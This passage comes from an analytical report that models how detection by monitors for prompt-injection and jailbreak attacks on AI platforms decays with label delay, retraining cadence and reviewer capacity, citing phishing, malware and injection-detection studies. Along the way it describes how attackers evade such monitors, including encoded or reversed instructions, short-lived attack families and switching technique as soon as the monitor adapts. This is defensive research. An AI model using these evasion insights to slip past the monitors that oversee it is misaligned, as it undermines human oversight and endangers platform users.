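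If the platform stops retraining a monitor, its detection rate falls as new attack families replace the ones it was trained on. Suppose this happens at a steady rate and takes L days, so that after t days new families make up a share t/L of attacks. If the monitor detects a share r_known of attacks from the old families and r_new of attacks from the new ones, its overall detection rate falls by (r_known − r_new) / L a day until it reaches r_new. With r_known = 0.98, r_new = 0.80 and L = 180, it falls by 3 percentage points a month. With the same r_known, r_new = 0.20 and L = 14, it falls by more than 5 points a day.

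### Four cases

All four cases use r_known = 0.98.

| Case | L | D | T | r_new | f | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived families | 180 | 30 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| Short-lived families | 14 | 30 | 7 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Short-lived families, adapted to the monitor | 14 | 30 | 7 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| The same, with faster labels and retraining | 14 | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.84 |

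In the first case, f is 33.5 / 180, or 0.19, and the average is 0.98 × 0.81 + 0.80 × 0.19. In the second and third cases, every family ends before its first label arrives, so even a monitor with perfect recall on known attacks would do no better.

Faster labels account for most of the recovery in the fourth case. If the platform retrained daily but still waited 30 days for labels, the detection rate would stay at 0.20. If it got labels in two days but retrained weekly, the rate would be about 0.67.

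The next table shows the average detection rate for other combinations, again with r_known = 0.98.

| r_new | f = 0.05 | f = 0.2 | f = 0.5 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.20 |

Lowering r_known from 0.98 to 0.90 reduces the overall detection rate by at most 8 percentage points anywhere in this table. Raising f from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces it by 23 points if r_new is 0.20, but only 5 if r_new is 0.80. So the delay relative to the attack's lifetime matters more than the monitor's initial accuracy, provided that new attacks are hard for the monitor to detect.

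### Waiting for the first confirmed case

A platform can choose T, but it has much less control over D, because it can't label an attack that nobody has found. Suppose a new attack family makes 20 attempts a day, the monitor flags 20 percent of them, and reviewers read 1 percent of all alerts, chosen at random. The family then produces four alerts and 0.04 confirmed cases a day, so the first confirmed case takes 25 days on average.

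The wait varies a lot around that average. There is a 57 percent chance that reviewers confirm nothing within 14 days, in which case a family that lasts 14 days ends before they find it. In the other 43 percent of cases, they find it early enough for retraining to help. With daily retraining and r_new = 0.20, the average detection rate against such families is about 0.37. Using a fixed delay of 25 days in the formula would give 0.20, which is too low.

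Low precision lengthens the wait because false alarms use up the reviewers' time. If reviewers read R alerts a day, a share p of alerts is real, and a share s of the real alerts belongs to the new family, then

average wait = 1 / (R × p × s)

Halving the precision therefore doubles the wait. Suppose reviewers read 100 alerts a day on the example platform, which has ten million conversations and 100 attacks a day. The monitor flags 4 of the new family's 20 attacks and 76 of the other 80.

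| False-positive rate | Alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Share of alerts reviewed | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,080 | 1 in 1,251 | 0.1% | 250 days |
| 0.1% | 10,080 | 1 in 126 | 1% | 25 days |
| 0.01% | 1,080 | 1 in 14 | 9% | 2.7 days |
| 0.001% | 180 | 4 in 9 | 56% | 11 hours |

A stricter threshold would usually also make the monitor flag fewer of the new attacks, but it can still speed up discovery. If it cut the false-positive rate from 0.1 to 0.01 percent and halved the number of flagged attacks from the new family, the wait would fall from 25 days to about five.

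When r_new is low, the monitor misses more of the new family's attacks and reviewers take longer to discover the family. If the monitor flags only 5 percent of these attacks instead of 20, the first confirmed case takes 100 days instead of 25. If it flags none, alert review will never find the family, and the platform has to rely on audits and incident reports. These estimates assume that reviewers pick alerts at random, which is optimistic. Reviewers who start with the highest scores may never get to a new family whose attacks score just above the threshold.

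A monitor's detection rate falls further as the system it watches grows, unless the review team grows too. Canale, who also studied malware detectors, simulated a large company's security system and allowed it ten false alarms a day. When he made the simulated company ten times as large and kept the same limit, the share of attacks detected halved.

One confirmed case may not be enough to retrain on, either. At 0.04 cases a day, collecting nine would take 225 days. Searching the logs after the first confirmation could turn up the other eight much sooner.

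### How long attacks last

Estimates of L depend heavily on what counts as one family. In *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?*, Simoiu, Zand and colleagues (2020) used Gmail's grouping of emails with similar content to sort 1.2 billion phishing and malware emails into campaigns. Of the malware campaigns, 89 percent lasted a single day, and the median phishing campaign lasted three days or less. The researchers think attackers probably changed the emails so often to avoid detection.

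Grouping attacks by the story told to the victim gives longer campaign lifetimes. In *Tracking What Works*, Ruellan (2026) studied infostealers, programs that steal passwords and other data from a victim's computer. Victims usually install them thinking they are getting something else, such as a cracked copy of Photoshop or a game cheat. Ruellan grouped infections by this lure and found 177 campaigns with a median lifespan of 22 days. The observation window was only 47 days, so some campaigns must have lasted longer than the data could show.

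Injections on web pages can last for months. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues rechecked injections they had found in the HTML of web pages, mostly from an October snapshot, and about 34 percent were gone. If injections disappear at a steady rate, the average one would last roughly another seven months. Pages run by thieves probably disappear sooner.

The choice of L also limits the plausible values of r_new. A reworded email starts a new family by Gmail's grouping, but a detector may recognise it easily because it uses the same trick. The lowest detection rates come from new techniques, which attackers invent less often than once a fortnight. The third case combines a lifetime typical of rewording with a detection rate typical of a new technique, so it is close to a worst case. Attackers with good automated tools might achieve it, since researchers with such tools broke most of the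 published defences they tested.

### How long discovery takes

The best measurements of discovery times come from phishing. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used server records from a financial company that phishers often impersonate. Many fake pages load images from the real company's website, so its servers could record visits to those pages. The average attack lasted 21 hours from first to last victim. Security organisations detected it after nine hours, and browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their full effect. So even with same-day labels, D was more than 40 percent of L.

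*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) reports much longer delays for phishing domains, with a median of 16.3 days for domains that criminals registered themselves and 42.4 days for all phishing domains. These figures count from the domain's registration, which may be long before the first attack, so they overstate D. The median was 1.4 days for domains imitating the US Postal Service but 440 days for those imitating Microsoft.

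The one useful case involving attacks on agents comes from ClawHub, a marketplace for add-on "skills" that agents can install. A security company began auditing it in late January 2026. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the company disclosed a campaign of malicious skills on 1 February, and by 5 February researchers had attributed at least 1,184 of them to twelve accounts. Malicious skills can evidently be found quickly once somebody looks, but these dates don't show how long they had been available before the audit.

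### How well monitors detect unfamiliar attacks

Akhi (2026) tested this directly in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* by training a small classifier on some types of injection and withholding others. The classifier caught every test attack of the types it was trained on. Of the withheld types, it caught 88 percent of attacks that split an instruction into two parts, but only 18 percent of those that disguised the instruction, such as by encoding it or writing it backwards.

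Canale's security simulation gave a similarly low figure. A complete system with a language model making some of the final decisions found 57 to 61 percent of attacks within its limit on false alarms, but it found just 17 percent of attacks of the types that Canale had kept out of the tuning. The attacks targeted a company's computers and staff accounts, so these results are only indirectly relevant to agents.

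At the other extreme, *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector on four families of attack, leaving each out of training in turn. The detector caught an average of 99.98 percent of attacks from the family left out, with no false alarms. All four families try to make a model reveal its system prompt, so a detector trained on three of them probably recognises the fourth more easily than it would recognise attacks with a different goal.

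### Which inputs have evidence behind them

"Measured" in the table means measured on attacks against language models or agents. "Borrowed" values come from fields such as phishing and card fraud.

| Input | Values used | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_known | 0.98 | 99.8% for Piet and colleagues' retrained jailbreak detector; 100% for Akhi's classifier on familiar types | Measured on single messages, not whole conversations |
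| r_new | 0.80 and 0.20 | 10% to nearly 100% | Measured, but the range is too wide to choose a value |
| L, long | 180 days | Roughly seven more months for injections in web pages | Measured indirectly |
| L, short | 14 days | 1 to 3 days for email campaigns, 22 for infostealers | Borrowed |
| D, slow | 30 days | About a month for many card payments; 16 to 42 days for phishing domains | Borrowed |
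| D, fast | 2 days | 9 hours for phishing pages | Guessed for agents |
| T | 7 days and 1 day | Weekly in jailbreak research, daily in card fraud | The platform's choice |
| Attempts a day, share of alerts reviewed | 20 and 1% | None | Guessed |

The value for r_known may be too high. Pramod and colleagues' best monitors caught more than 99 percent of injections, but they could flag up to 10 percent of harmless transcripts, too many for a large platform to accept. Akhi's classifier had a perfect score on familiar types but caught only 22 percent of 60 human-written injections from a public dataset. Attacks generated for a test can look more familiar than attacks in actual use.

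### Comparison with measured decay

Piet and colleagues' jailbreak data offer a partial check on the decay model. Their fixed detector started at 99.8 percent and still caught 94.5 percent of jailbreaks in the last month, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. With L = 180 and r_new = 0.80, the model predicts a drop to 80 percent by then.

Two explanations fit a loss of only 5.3 points. If the detector catches 80 percent of unfamiliar jailbreaks, about 27 percent of the last month's jailbreaks were unfamiliar to it. If it catches only 12 percent, about what it managed on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak, then 6 percent were unfamiliar. Many slightly new attacks can produce the same total loss as a few very new ones. But if every attacker switched to unfamiliar jailbreaks, the detector would catch 80 percent of them under the first explanation and 12 percent under the second. So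 a slow decline in the past gives little reassurance about what would happen if attackers started to adapt.

The formula also overstates how much detection is lost in these data when retraining is infrequent. Piet and colleagues tried retraining every two months with true labels and no label delay. With T = 60, D = 0 and the same L and r_new, the formula gives an expected detection rate of about 96.5 percent. They measured 99.6 percent at a false-positive rate of 0.3 percent, and r_new would have to be about 0.99 for the formula to match that. The detector may have improved at recognising new templates as its training data grew more varied, whereas the decay model keeps r_new constant.

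Canale's malware data show that the formula also errs in the other direction. In the worst months, most of the malware that the fixed classifier missed came from families it had been trained on. The formula doesn't account for these misses because it also holds r_known constant.

### Which way the assumptions err

Steady volume is the easiest assumption to test. Oest and colleagues found that 38 percent of phishing victims arrived after detection, which came nine hours into a 21-hour period. If victims had arrived evenly, the share would have been 57 percent. Browser warnings kept some later victims away, so the difference overstates how front-loaded the attacks were.

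Ruellan found that infostealer campaigns using cracked software reached an average of 48 percent of their infections by day 5 and 64 percent by day 10, and concluded that they start with a surge. But much of this early concentration comes from averaging short and long campaigns together, since a campaign that lasts three days has all its infections by day 5 even if they arrive evenly. A rough calculation from the published lifespans suggests that campaigns with steady volume would average 42 and 60 percent, so the surge at the start is real but seems modest.

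The formula overestimates the detection rate when attacks are front-loaded, because more of them come before the monitor has learned the family. If twice as many attacks as expected came in the first two and a half days of the fourth case, the detection rate would be 0.70 instead of 0.84. The formula would underestimate the rate for an attacker who tests a technique quietly and then expands.

Using a typical family's lifetime causes a larger error when most attacks belong to unusual families. In the Gmail data, the largest 10 percent of phishing campaigns sent 76 percent of the emails. In Oest and colleagues' data, the largest 10 percent of attacks accounted for 89 percent of victims, and some stayed online for up to nine months. If nine families in ten last 3 days, the tenth lasts 180 days, and all have the same daily volume, the long-lived family produces 87 percent of the attacks. With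 D = 30, T = 7 and r_new = 0.20, using the median lifetime of 3 days gives an estimated detection rate of 0.20, but the average over all attacks is 0.75.

It is probably too optimistic to assume that a monitor relearns completely. Akhi added just 24 examples of the two main withheld types to the training data, and accuracy on a test of the remaining examples and harmless prompts rose from 67 to 96.5 percent. The improvement held for wordings and encodings that weren't among the 24. But the classifier had learned to flag the format itself. On a separate set of prompts with new kinds of encoding, it caught 96 percent of the malicious ones, up from 23 percent, but passed only 9 percent of the harmless ones, down from 92 percent.

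A platform that retrained in this way would have to either accept more false alarms, which would lower precision and delay the discovery of the next family, or set a stricter threshold, which would lose some of the improvement. If the monitor's detection rate on families it had learned were only 0.70, the rate in the fourth case would be 0.61. Adding harmless examples in the same format should help, and a platform can take these from its own traffic.

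New families are also not independent of old ones. *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks* (2019) found phishing emails that reappeared in slightly different form five or six weeks later, perhaps to get past updated spam filters. The 1,184 malicious skills could count as hundreds of families or as one campaign by the holders of twelve accounts. When a new family resembles an old one by accident or laziness, the monitor is more likely to catch it, and the formula overestimates how fast detection falls. But when attackers keep whichever variant gets past the current monitor, the resemblance doesn't help, and an r_new measured on randomly chosen families is too high.

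The formula also treats L as fixed, although attackers may drop a technique because the monitor has learned it. Suppose they notice and switch S days after the monitor learns it. The family then lasts L = D + T/2 + S days, so faster relearning shortens both L and the delay. The table uses r_known = 0.98 and r_new = 0.20.

| Attackers switch after | Detection rate with D = 30, T = 7 | Detection rate with D = 2, T = 1 |
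|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 1 day | 0.22 | 0.42 |

Even with fast labels and daily retraining, the monitor still misses more than half of the attacks from attackers who notice within a day. But these attackers need a new technique every three or four days instead of every five weeks. If each technique takes money or effort to develop, some attacks will stop being profitable, a benefit that the detection rate doesn't measure.
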